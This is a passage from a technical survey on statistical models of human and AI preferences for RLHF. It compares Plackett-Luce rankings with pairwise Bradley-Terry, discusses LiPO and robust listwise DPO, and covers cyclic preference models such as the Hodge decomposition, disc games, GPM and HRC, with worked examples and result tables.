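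Both estimators are consistent. With N rankings, their errors shrink as √(d/N), at least for the differences between responses that the data cover. Splitting a ranking into pairs works because each pair within a Plackett-Luce ranking follows Bradley-Terry. But it treats the pairs as independent when they are not, since a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The full likelihood accounts for this dependence, and its estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. For a fixed number of rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove a worse error bound for the full likelihood, by a factor that grows with the length of the ranking, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

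The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. With the full likelihood, a ranking of n responses is then as informative as 2(n − Hₙ) independent comparisons between random pairs of them, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. After splitting, it is as informative as 3n(n − 1) / (2(n + 1)) such comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value when split into pairs | Value with full likelihood |
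|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from asking for a ranking. A ranking of four responses gives as much information as 3.6 comparisons even when it is split into pairs, and the full likelihood adds only 0.2 more. For nine responses, the longest lists in the InstructGPT project, the full likelihood adds about 14%. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had a smaller error than splitting for both four and nine responses, and the difference was larger for nine.

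The full likelihood's advantage over splitting rankings into pairs depends on raters picking the best response first, then the best of those remaining, and so on, as Plackett-Luce assumes. If raters instead eliminate the worst response first, each pair still follows Bradley-Terry, so splitting still converges on the right rewards, but the full likelihood generally does not converge on them.

The Plackett-Luce model may also overstate the value of a ranking. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the fact that non-overlapping pairs within a Plackett-Luce ranking are independent. One ranking of n responses thus gives about n/2 independent comparisons, so raters need to answer proportionally fewer questions. But they warn that this may be an artifact of the model. If a developer asked one person to rank five copies of A and five of B, the answer would count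 as five independent comparisons of A with B under the model. In practice, a rater who likes A would put all five copies of it first. Asking someone to rank more responses shows more about that person's taste, but it cannot replace asking more people.

Developers can also get more information from each ranking by choosing which responses people rank. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for selecting the short lists that would be most informative for fitting a Plackett-Luce model. There are nearly four million ways to choose four responses from 100, so the method searches a random sample of lists at each step. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options, which would limit the length of each list.

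More accurate rewards do not guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses, one of which the data rarely cover. Because of this gap, always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward fails however much data there is. They address this by lowering the estimated reward where the data are sparse, which helps with both pairs and rankings.

### LiPO

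Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, made an early comparison of listwise losses for language models. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a T5 model and compared every pair using an 11-billion-parameter reward model. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. They trained separate policies on the same lists using DPO on all pairs, listwise DPO, and a new loss called LiPO-λ. The table gives win rates, judged by PaLM 2, against the reference answers in a Reddit summarization dataset and Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

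| Policy and dataset | DPO on all pairs | Listwise DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters, summaries | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 770 million parameters, dialogue | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| 11 billion parameters, summaries | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| 11 billion parameters, dialogue | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |

The Plackett-Luce likelihood brought no improvement, but most of the losses, including ordinary DPO on all pairs, did better with more than two responses per prompt. The longer lists required more reward-model computation but no extra work from people, so the result does not show how much human rankings would help.

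Although LiPO-λ uses the whole list, it is a weighted version of pairwise DPO. A pair gets more weight if its labels are further apart or if swapping the two responses would change the top of the policy's current ranking more. Plackett-Luce uses only the order of the labels, so it treats 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ's gain probably comes in part from using the strength of preference, which the other losses discard.

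Human raters also favored LiPO-λ. Asked to pick the best of three summaries, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, pairwise DPO's 19% and listwise DPO's 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The losses came out in the same order when tested on human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, but with only 155 test prompts, the differences amount to a few prompts each.

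### Rankings from a vision-language model

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the likelihood by training on rankings of the same length, collected in the same way. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings with either the Plackett-Luce likelihood or Bradley-Terry on all pairs. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

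| Images ranked | Drawer, PL | Drawer, pairs | Door, PL | Door, pairs | Button, PL | Button, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 40% | 44% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 84% | 48% | 52% | 41% | 45% |
| 5 | 81% | 89% | 54% | 47% | 26% | 7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference, 26% against 7%, favors Plackett-Luce, but correcting for the number of tests raises its p-value from 0.045 to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues emphasize that Plackett-Luce was competitive on each task for at least one ranking length, which is a lenient standard with three lengths to choose from.

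The experiment does not clearly show a benefit from rankings either. When the vision-language model was asked the same number of questions, but with only two images in each, the success rates were 89%, 39% and 38%. There may still be a real benefit, because the standard errors were as large as 22 points and higher success rates were possible on the harder tasks. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time with the door and 88% with the button. The researchers also cite a theoretical study by Lee, Yi and Oh, which found that longer rankings can make learning more efficient, but that splitting them worked better in practice than using the full likelihood.

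### Rankings with errors

A mistake at the top of a ranking affects the Plackett-Luce likelihood more than a swap between two similar responses, because the first choice is from the full list. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, protect against errors by training for the worst case. They assume that the recorded ranking could be wrong with probability up to ρ, and replace the listwise loss with

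(1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (largest loss on any ranking).

Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have over 3.6 million, but sorting the responses by score is enough to find the worst one. The numerators of the Plackett-Luce formula have the same product in every order, so only the denominators change a ranking's probability. The denominators are largest when the highest-scoring responses stay in the pool longest, so the worst ranking runs from the lowest current score to the highest. The extra term penalizes large gaps between scores because they lead to a high loss if the ranking is reversed.

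They trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and measured how well the scores reproduced held-out rankings. The table gives Kendall's correlation for ordinary DPO, listwise DPO and the robust version with ρ = 0.05. For the corrupted data, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top of every training ranking.

| Model and data | DPO | Listwise DPO | Robust listwise DPO |
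|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 8 billion parameters, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, corrupted | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| 8 billion parameters, corrupted | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The listwise losses have an advantage here that comes from using more of the ranking, not from the likelihood. The DPO baseline trains only on the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response is always wrong, the baseline has little left to learn from, while the listwise losses can still use the order of the other three. DPO on all pairs could use that order too, so it would be the fairer baseline. The robust correction improved results further on corrupted data and made them slightly worse on clean data, but it needs tuning. With ρ = 0.10, the 8-billion-parameter model's correlation on corrupted data fell to 0.076, below that of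 ordinary listwise DPO.

In a second experiment, the policy generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model, using four responses per prompt instead of two lowered the win rate from 25.0% to 23.8%. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 raised the win rate to 28.9% with four responses and 27.7% with two, so most of the improvement did not require ranking more than two responses.

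## Statistical models of cyclic preferences

Plackett-Luce and the tie models give each response one score, so they cannot represent a cycle. Some statisticians add a cyclic component to the scores, which treats cycles as part of the preferences themselves. Others combine several transitive orderings, so the average can contain a cycle even though no single ordering does.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a preference matrix

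Let M(A, B) be the log-odds of A over B. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so M(B, A) = −M(A, B). Mathematicians call a matrix with this property skew-symmetric. Under Bradley-Terry each entry is the difference between two scores, and the differences cancel around any three responses:

M(A, B) + M(B, C) + M(C, A) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

The sum on the left is the curl of the trio. If the curl is zero for every trio, the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Each response's score can then be its log-odds against a fixed but arbitrary response C, because zero curl makes M(A, B) equal to M(A, C) − M(B, C), the difference between the scores of A and B.

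When some curls are not zero, the Hodge decomposition splits the matrix into a transitive part, made of score differences, and a cyclic part, in which each response's row sums to zero. A response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, counting zero against itself. Subtracting the score differences from the matrix leaves the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88). The table shows the decomposition for two possible values of M(A, C).

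| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds when M(A, C) = 1** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Transitive part (scores 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cyclic part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Log-odds when M(A, C) = −1** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transitive part (scores 1/3, 0, −1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Cyclic part | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

When M(A, C) = 1, A beats C with probability 0.73. The three preferences are then transitive, with the order A, B, C, but they don't follow Bradley-Terry, which would require log-odds of 4 for A over C. When M(A, C) = −1, C beats A with probability 0.73 and the preferences form a cycle.

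A cyclic part therefore doesn't always produce a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out the thresholds for scores of α, 0 and −α with a cyclic part of β on each edge. The preferences form a cycle only if β exceeds 2α, and they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity as long as β is at most α/2.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. The squared entries of the two parts therefore add up to the sum of squared entries in the whole matrix, and each part's share of that total can be calculated. The cyclic part's share is a third when M(A, C) = 1 and 93% when M(A, C) = −1.

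For n responses, the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free parameters, or 36 for ten responses. Any cyclic part can be built from cycles of three responses, but ten responses contain 120 trios, so the same cyclic part can be built in many ways. Singh and Davidov look for the one that uses the fewest trios.

### What scores lose when the curl is not zero

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) average the squared curl over random trios of responses. They prove that this average is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They also bound the excess of the best achievable DPO loss over the loss of the true probabilities. One term of the bound comes from the network's limited capacity, and a larger network can make it as small as desired. The other comes from the curl and does not depend on the network's size. If the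 log-odds and scores are bounded, some of this excess loss is unavoidable.

In the case with M(A, C) = 1, if each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. Their average loss is 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the true probabilities. The scores still order every pair correctly, but they make the preference for A over C the strongest of the three when it is the weakest. They give probabilities of 0.73 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.88 for A over C, whereas the true probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73.

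The best Bradley-Terry scores matched the transitive part in that case, but they generally don't. When M(A, C) = −1, the best scores are about 0.20, 0 and −0.20, while the transitive part is 1/3, 0 and −1/3. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that with win-loss data this distortion can occur even when the set of comparisons is balanced, so they estimate the transitive and cyclic parts together.

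### The Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model

In the Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model (BIBT), the log-odds for a pair are a score difference plus a cyclic term. The cyclic part has so many free parameters that chance results could easily look like cycles. A horseshoe prior reduces this risk by pulling most of the cyclic parameters toward zero while letting those with strong evidence stay large. Fitting the model gives a probability distribution over matrices of pairwise log-odds, and hence the probability that each form of stochastic transitivity (weak, moderate or strong) holds.

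The version with covariates, CA-BIBT, adds known properties of each pair. A property of single responses, such as length, enters as the difference between the two responses, so it affects only the transitive part, while a property of the pair can contribute to cycles. In RLHF, for instance, a difference in tone might count only when both responses are correct.

Okahara and his coauthors demonstrate this on 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates, so the model included sex and mating as covariates. The cyclic part made up 43% of the fitted matrix, and the covariates explained about a third of it. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her. The model gave essentially no probability to weak stochastic transitivity.

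The canaries fought about 240 times per pair on average. A second dataset, on nine guanacos (relatives of the llama), has only 503 encounters, or about 14 per pair. For the guanacos, the model gave weak stochastic transitivity a probability of 0.63, which is too uncertain to show whether it holds.

In simulations with ten items and 20 comparisons per pair, Okahara and colleagues generated matrices with a large cyclic part. The 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained a pair's true log-odds only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for BIBT. For the transitive part, Bradley-Terry's intervals contained the true value 92% of the time, compared with 95% for BIBT. Ignoring the cycles therefore mostly made the predictions for individual pairs worse, not the scores. The researchers generated the data from their own model, which favors BIBT.

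BIBT can estimate the log-odds of a pair that nobody has compared only by extrapolating from its assumptions. The computation it requires also rises steeply with the number of items. A model for larger or sparser datasets needs a simpler description of the cyclic part.

### The disc game

The simplest such description comes from research on game-playing agents. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define a "disc game" in which each player is a point inside a circle. The advantage of v = (v₁, v₂) over w = (w₁, w₂) is

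v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the center and the sine of the angle from v to w. A player therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If the advantage is the log-odds of winning, a radius of about 1.39 gives the cyclic part of 5/3 from the earlier example.

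The same formula can represent scores. If each response is the point (r, 1), where r is its reward, the advantage of one over another is r₁ · 1 − 1 · r₂ = r₁ − r₂, the Bradley-Terry log-odds. Bradley-Terry is the case in which all the points lie on one straight line. Moving them off the line allows cycles, and two numbers per response are enough to reproduce any matrix for three responses exactly.

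Larger matrices may need a sum of several disc games. In a single disc game, ten points around a circle form a cycle of ten, but each point also beats the others less than half a turn ahead. If each of ten responses instead beats only the next one, loses only to the previous one and ties with the rest, the matrix has rank 8, by a formula from Balduzzi and colleagues. Each disc game has rank 2, so this matrix requires four of them.

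### Low-rank matrices

A sum of a few disc games is a low-rank matrix. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) limit the total size of the disc games, measured by the nuclear norm, rather than fixing their number in advance. They then find the matrix within this limit that makes the observed results most likely. This matrix can combine a few strong patterns with many weak ones. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

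Their main theorem bounds the average squared error of the estimated probabilities. For n items, it is at most a constant times

C · √(1 / (pn)),

where C is the nuclear-norm limit divided by n, and p is the rate at which pairs are compared. The product pn is roughly the number of opponents each item meets. Lee and Chen also prove that no other method can improve on this rate for all matrices within the limit. The guarantee does not require repeated comparisons of the same pair, because each item's results against many opponents help to locate it.

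The theorem requires p to be at least of the order of log(n)/n, since with fewer comparisons the items are likely to fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them. Fang and colleagues report the same threshold for Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry has only n − 1 scores to estimate, so if the model is correct, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/(pn). Halving the error takes twice as many opponents under Bradley-Terry, but four times as many under the bound for the low-rank model.

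Lee and Chen tested both models on professional matches, holding out 30% of the results.

| Dataset | Players | Pairs that met | Accuracy, low-rank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

In the strategy video game StarCraft II, players choose among units that counter one another, so cycles are plausible. Lee and Chen suggest that tennis professionals have to be good all-round because opponents soon exploit any weakness. The extra flexibility did not help in tennis, though it did little harm.

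They also report that 70% of trios in the fitted StarCraft matrix violate stochastic transitivity. Their definition matches strong stochastic transitivity, which a trio can violate without forming a cycle. If the log-odds in the matrix were independent and random, 75% of trios would violate it. Most pairs of players never met, so errors in the estimates could account for many of the violations. The gain in accuracy on held-out matches is better evidence that one score per player is not enough.

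### Mixtures of transitive orderings

A mixture model explains cycles without any cyclic part. It assumes several groups of raters, or several states of mind in one rater, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. If group k has a share π_k and gives response y a score of r_k(y), then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Σ_k π_k · σ(r_k(y₁) − r_k(y₂)).

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models does the same for rankings. Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose majority preferences formed a cycle in an earlier example, are a mixture of three equal groups with one person in each.

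As in the reanalysis of Tversky's data, a mixture of orderings requires the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A to sum to at most 2. In the worked example, they sum to 2.49 when M(A, C) = −1 and 2.03 when M(A, C) = 1, so no mixture fits either case. The second case still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the limit. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither condition implies the other. With up to five options, some mixture fits whenever every trio respects the limit in both directions, but with more options, further conditions apply.

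*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even when a mixture fits, pairwise choices alone may not reveal the groups without further structure. Assuming a small number of Bradley-Terry groups can supply that structure. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the exact pairwise probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models if there are at least five items, apart from exceptional cases that have zero probability. Counting the unknowns helps explain why five are needed. With n items, two groups have 2(n − 1) scores and one unknown share, or 2n − 1 unknowns. Four items give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairs, while five items give 9 unknowns and 10 pairs. By the same count, three groups need at least seven items, but Fang and colleagues say that many such cases are still unproved.

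Groups are easier to identify from rankings than from separate comparisons because all the preferences in one ranking come from the same person. Two separate comparisons may come from members of different groups, so they don't show which preferences belong to the same group. According to Fang and colleagues, full rankings of eight items can identify up to six Plackett-Luce groups, apart from exceptional cases.

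Whether a cycle comes from groups of users also affects what a developer can do about it. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, model users as a mixture of Plackett-Luce groups and let each user choose among k responses. They prove that some policy can win at least k/(k + 1) of the time (three quarters for k = 3) against any policy that offers one response. Different users can pick different favorites from the same list. A cyclic matrix alone does not give this guarantee, because it does not determine which of three responses a user would choose.

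### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues' tests ruled out a single noisy ordering in the choices of seven language models. They also fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings to the same choices, using a model in which some of the choices under each ordering can be random. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings have equal weight.

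| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

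Some of the orderings have a clear meaning. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, one ordering with a weight of 59% favored children and pregnant women, and another with 26% favored doctors and executives. Others reflect confusion about particular facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight.

To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues split the pairs into fifths and predicted every choice in each fifth using statistical models fitted to the other four. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as both an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and one with random choices added. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Several models still had two or more effective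 orderings on jokes and city populations, so a high count is weak evidence unless the mixture also predicts better.

The mixture also leaves some of the violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, although the researchers' test had rejected any single ordering. For example, it has one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, despite significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The prior favors fewer orderings and may have suppressed others, or the violations may have another source. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They also compared the mixture only with single orderings. Its better predictions show that one ordering is too few, but a model with a cyclic part might have predicted the choices just as well.

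### Telling the two accounts apart

Pairwise probabilities can rule out a mixture model but not a model with a cyclic part, because an unrestricted matrix can fit any set of pairwise probabilities. When a cycle stays within the limit for mixtures, both models fit equally well.

Asking each rater about all three pairs can settle some of these cases. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the raters are people like Ana, Ben and Chloe with fixed preferences, nobody's three answers will form a cycle. If every rater has the same cyclic preferences and answers each question independently, a third of them will give cyclic answers, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Among ten such raters, the chance of seeing no cycle is under 2%. Real raters make mistakes, so the test would need more raters.

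This test fails if a rater switches between orderings from one question to the next, as the mixture for language models assumes, because the answers are then independent, as they would be under a cyclic matrix with the same probabilities. In that case, only a cycle above the limit can distinguish the two accounts, and confirming such a cycle takes many repetitions. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain damage, tested the limit with 15 choices for each of the ten pairs among five items, or 150 choices per person.

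The number of comparisons each model needs depends partly on how many free numbers it has to estimate.

| Model | Free numbers for n responses | For ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | n − 1 | 9 |
| One disc game | 2n − 3 | 17 |
| Mixture of two Bradley-Terry models | 2n − 1 | 19 |
| Full matrix, as in BIBT | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 |

One disc game and a mixture of two groups are about equally complex, so neither clearly needs less data. However, Lee and Chen's method has an error guarantee, while Fang and colleagues describe the methods for fitting mixtures as mostly empirical. Chawla and colleagues asked for at least 9,800 choices per model and task. In their simulations, the fitting procedure recovered small numbers of orderings well but was less accurate with five.

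A full matrix needs many comparisons of every pair. In the BIBT simulations with 20 comparisons per pair, the 95% intervals extended about 0.87 on either side of the estimated log-odds. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to log-odds of 0.69, so 20 comparisons would often fail to show even which response is more likely to win.

RLHF datasets commonly have only one comparison per prompt. With such data, a developer can learn a cyclic part or a set of groups only by using a network that predicts preferences from the text and so shares information across prompts.

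## Language-model preference models that can represent cycles

A language model that predicts preferences from the text can represent cycles in two ways. It can process both responses together, or turn each into a short vector and combine the vectors with a formula that allows cycles.

### Models that read both responses together

A pair model takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and predicts which response the rater preferred. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. PairRM joins the three texts with separators and adds a classification layer at the last token. The other design prompts a language model to output 1 or 2 for the better of two summaries and uses the model's raw score for one chosen token as the log-odds.

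A pair model can give any probability to any pair, so it can represent a cycle. It can also represent a rater whose criterion changes from pair to pair.

The freedom to represent cycles makes errors larger when Bradley-Terry is correct. Suppose K responses are equally good and raters compare every pair equally often. Estimating each pair separately then gives an average squared error in the log-odds K/2 times as large as fitting one score per response. For ten responses, the root-mean-square error is about 2.2 times as large. A network reduces this penalty by sharing information across prompts, but it can still be wrong about unfamiliar pairs. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, warn that policy training can systematically favor responses that the preference model overvalues, which amplifies errors instead of averaging them out. They train language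 models to find pairs on which several preference models disagree, for people to label next.

Like AI judges, pair models have position bias, because a language model processes text from left to right. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces this bias, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Averaging over both orders makes the predictions consistent but requires a second call to the model.

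The number of calls to a pair model grows with the square of the number of responses. A reward model scores K responses in K calls, while a pair model needs K(K − 1)/2 calls to compare every pair, or K(K − 1) to compare each pair in both orders. Five responses take 5 calls with a reward model and up to 20 with a pair model, and 64 responses take 64 and up to 4,032. Each call to the pair model also has to process two responses instead of one.

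Generative judges write their verdicts as text, often after some reasoning. They can express a cycle if they compare two responses at a time, but not if they give each response a fixed rating. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked judges to pick the best of four responses and also to rate each one alone, then reported whichever method worked better for each judge. Neither method yields a cycle. Cycles in pairwise judgments need not reflect human preferences, since Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent orderings even for city populations.

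### How GPM works

The General Preference embedding Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues needs only one call per response. Like a reward model, it takes the prompt and a single response as input, but it outputs 2k numbers instead of one. Each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, and each plane is a disc game like those in the previous section.

With one plane, if y₁ has the vector v = (v₁, v₂) and y₂ has the vector w = (w₁, w₂), the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ are

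s(y₁, y₂) = λ(x) · (v₁w₂ − v₂w₁).

The expression in brackets comes from the matrix

R = [0 −1; 1 0],

which rotates a vector counterclockwise by a quarter turn. Rotating v and taking the dot product with w gives v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The matrix is skew-symmetric, so the probabilities of the two possible wins always sum to one and presentation order cannot matter. With k planes, GPM calculates this term in each plane and adds the results.

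Each plane has its own scale λ(x), which is never negative and depends only on the prompt, so one plane can count for more on a coding question and another on a request for a poem. GPM rescales each response's full vector to length 1, which keeps the log-odds bounded. Training minimizes the usual loss, −log σ(s/0.1), on the rater's choice. Dividing by 0.1 lets bounded scores produce confident predictions.

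As in the disc game, Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1). These vectors vary in length, but the normalized version requires length 1. With one plane, it can therefore only approximate Bradley-Terry, by placing all responses on a short arc and using a large scale. With a second plane, it can match Bradley-Terry exactly over any limited range of rewards. The second plane takes up the remaining length, and its scale is zero so that it doesn't affect the preference.

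Zhang and colleagues prove that giving each response a vector of 2n numbers is enough to reproduce any matrix of log-odds for n responses, and that n numbers are enough when n is even. In their experiments, GPM uses two to eight numbers per response, so it can represent some cycles exactly but not every matrix.

They suggest that different planes could represent different qualities, such as helpfulness and style. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained a GPM with three planes, which they described roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They found that three planes were enough for their training data, and they say the best number depends on the data rather than on GPM. However, judging responses on several qualities does not by itself require a model that can represent cycles.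 If a rater adds up fixed scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, the total is a single score and the preferences are transitive.

### A cycle in one plane leaves no room for a winner

Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The bracket for A over B is 1 · √3/2 − 0 · (−1/2), or about 0.87, and it is the same for B over C and for C over A. Each response beats the next with probability 0.70 if the scale is 1, and 0.88 if the scale is 2.3.

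Now add a fourth response D = (d₁, d₂), which should beat all three. Its brackets are

- against A: −d₂
- against B: (√3/2)d₁ + d₂/2
- against C: −(√3/2)d₁ + d₂/2

These add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, however long D is. More generally, no response can beat every member of a cycle in one plane, because it beats only the responses less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, and those have a transitive order. A model with one plane therefore cannot represent an excellent answer that beats three flawed ones that form a cycle.

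A second plane solves the problem for this cycle. A, B and C are all at the same point in it, (1, 0), so they don't affect one another there. D is at the center of the first plane and at (0, −1) in the second, so it beats all three by the same amount, and the cycle in the first plane is unchanged.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycles prevent any other response from beating all their members. The cycle in its proof would fit in one plane, leaving the others free to represent such a response, but the problem does occur with different cycles. Suppose that each of five responses beats the next two and loses to the previous two, always by the same log-odds. Reproducing these log-odds exactly takes two planes, and the five vectors add up to zero. The log-odds of a sixth response in those planes against the five would also add up to zero, so it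 couldn't beat them all. A third plane would allow a sixth response to beat all five.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

To avoid this limit, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds a scalar reward to GPM:

s(y₁, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + (GPM term for y₁ and y₂).

One language model produces the reward, the vectors and the prompt-dependent scales through separate output layers, so HRC also needs only one model call per response. Because the GPM term is bounded, a response with a high enough reward beats every member of a cycle. The implementation also limits the reward to a fixed range, which must be wide enough for the reward to outweigh the GPM term.

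The reward acts as an extra plane in which every response has the form (r, 1). GPM with two planes can therefore represent everything that HRC with one plane can, apart from effects of the length limit. HRC may have an advantage in training, because it does not have to learn from data that one plane should behave like a score.

One test used artificial sets of four responses, in which one beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned the three comparisons with the dominant response, then toward 100% for the models that also learned the cycle. HRC learned the comparisons with the dominant response faster than GPM with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

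HRC is meant to separate the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part, as the Hodge decomposition does. This requires the vectors to average to zero, but with Gemma-2B and one plane, their average was about (0.13, −0.51).

To see why this matters, write [v, w] for v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ and let m be the average vector. If two responses have the vectors m + a and m + b, then

[m + a, m + b] = [a, m] − [b, m] + [a, b].

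The first two terms are a difference between two scores, so the GPM term contains a second, hidden reward. If the vectors scatter roughly evenly around the average reported for Gemma-2B, this hidden reward accounts for over 40% of the squared log-odds in the GPM term, which should be purely cyclic. The size of HRC's GPM term therefore does not measure how cyclic the preferences are. A developer could measure how cyclic they are by computing the log-odds between several responses to the same prompt and applying the Hodge decomposition to them.

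### Learning guarantees for bilinear preferences

GPM's formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each response's vector when the other is fixed. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a version that is simple enough for proofs. Each response has a known list φ of d features, and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

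where μ can be the logistic function and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r. This resembles GPM with r planes, if training changed only the last layer and the scales did not depend on the prompt. For one plane, Θ has 2d − 3 free numbers, about twice as many as a reward that is linear in the same features.

Their main theorem concerns the policy that would be optimal if the estimate of Θ were correct. It measures how far this policy's win rate, adjusted for a penalty such as the KL penalty, can fall below one half against the best opponent. With a strongly convex penalty, this shortfall is at most a constant times the average of

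‖(Θ − Θ̂)φ‖²

over the policy's own responses, where Θ̂ is the estimate. Halving the error in Θ therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The constant grows as the penalty gets weaker, and without a penalty the bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

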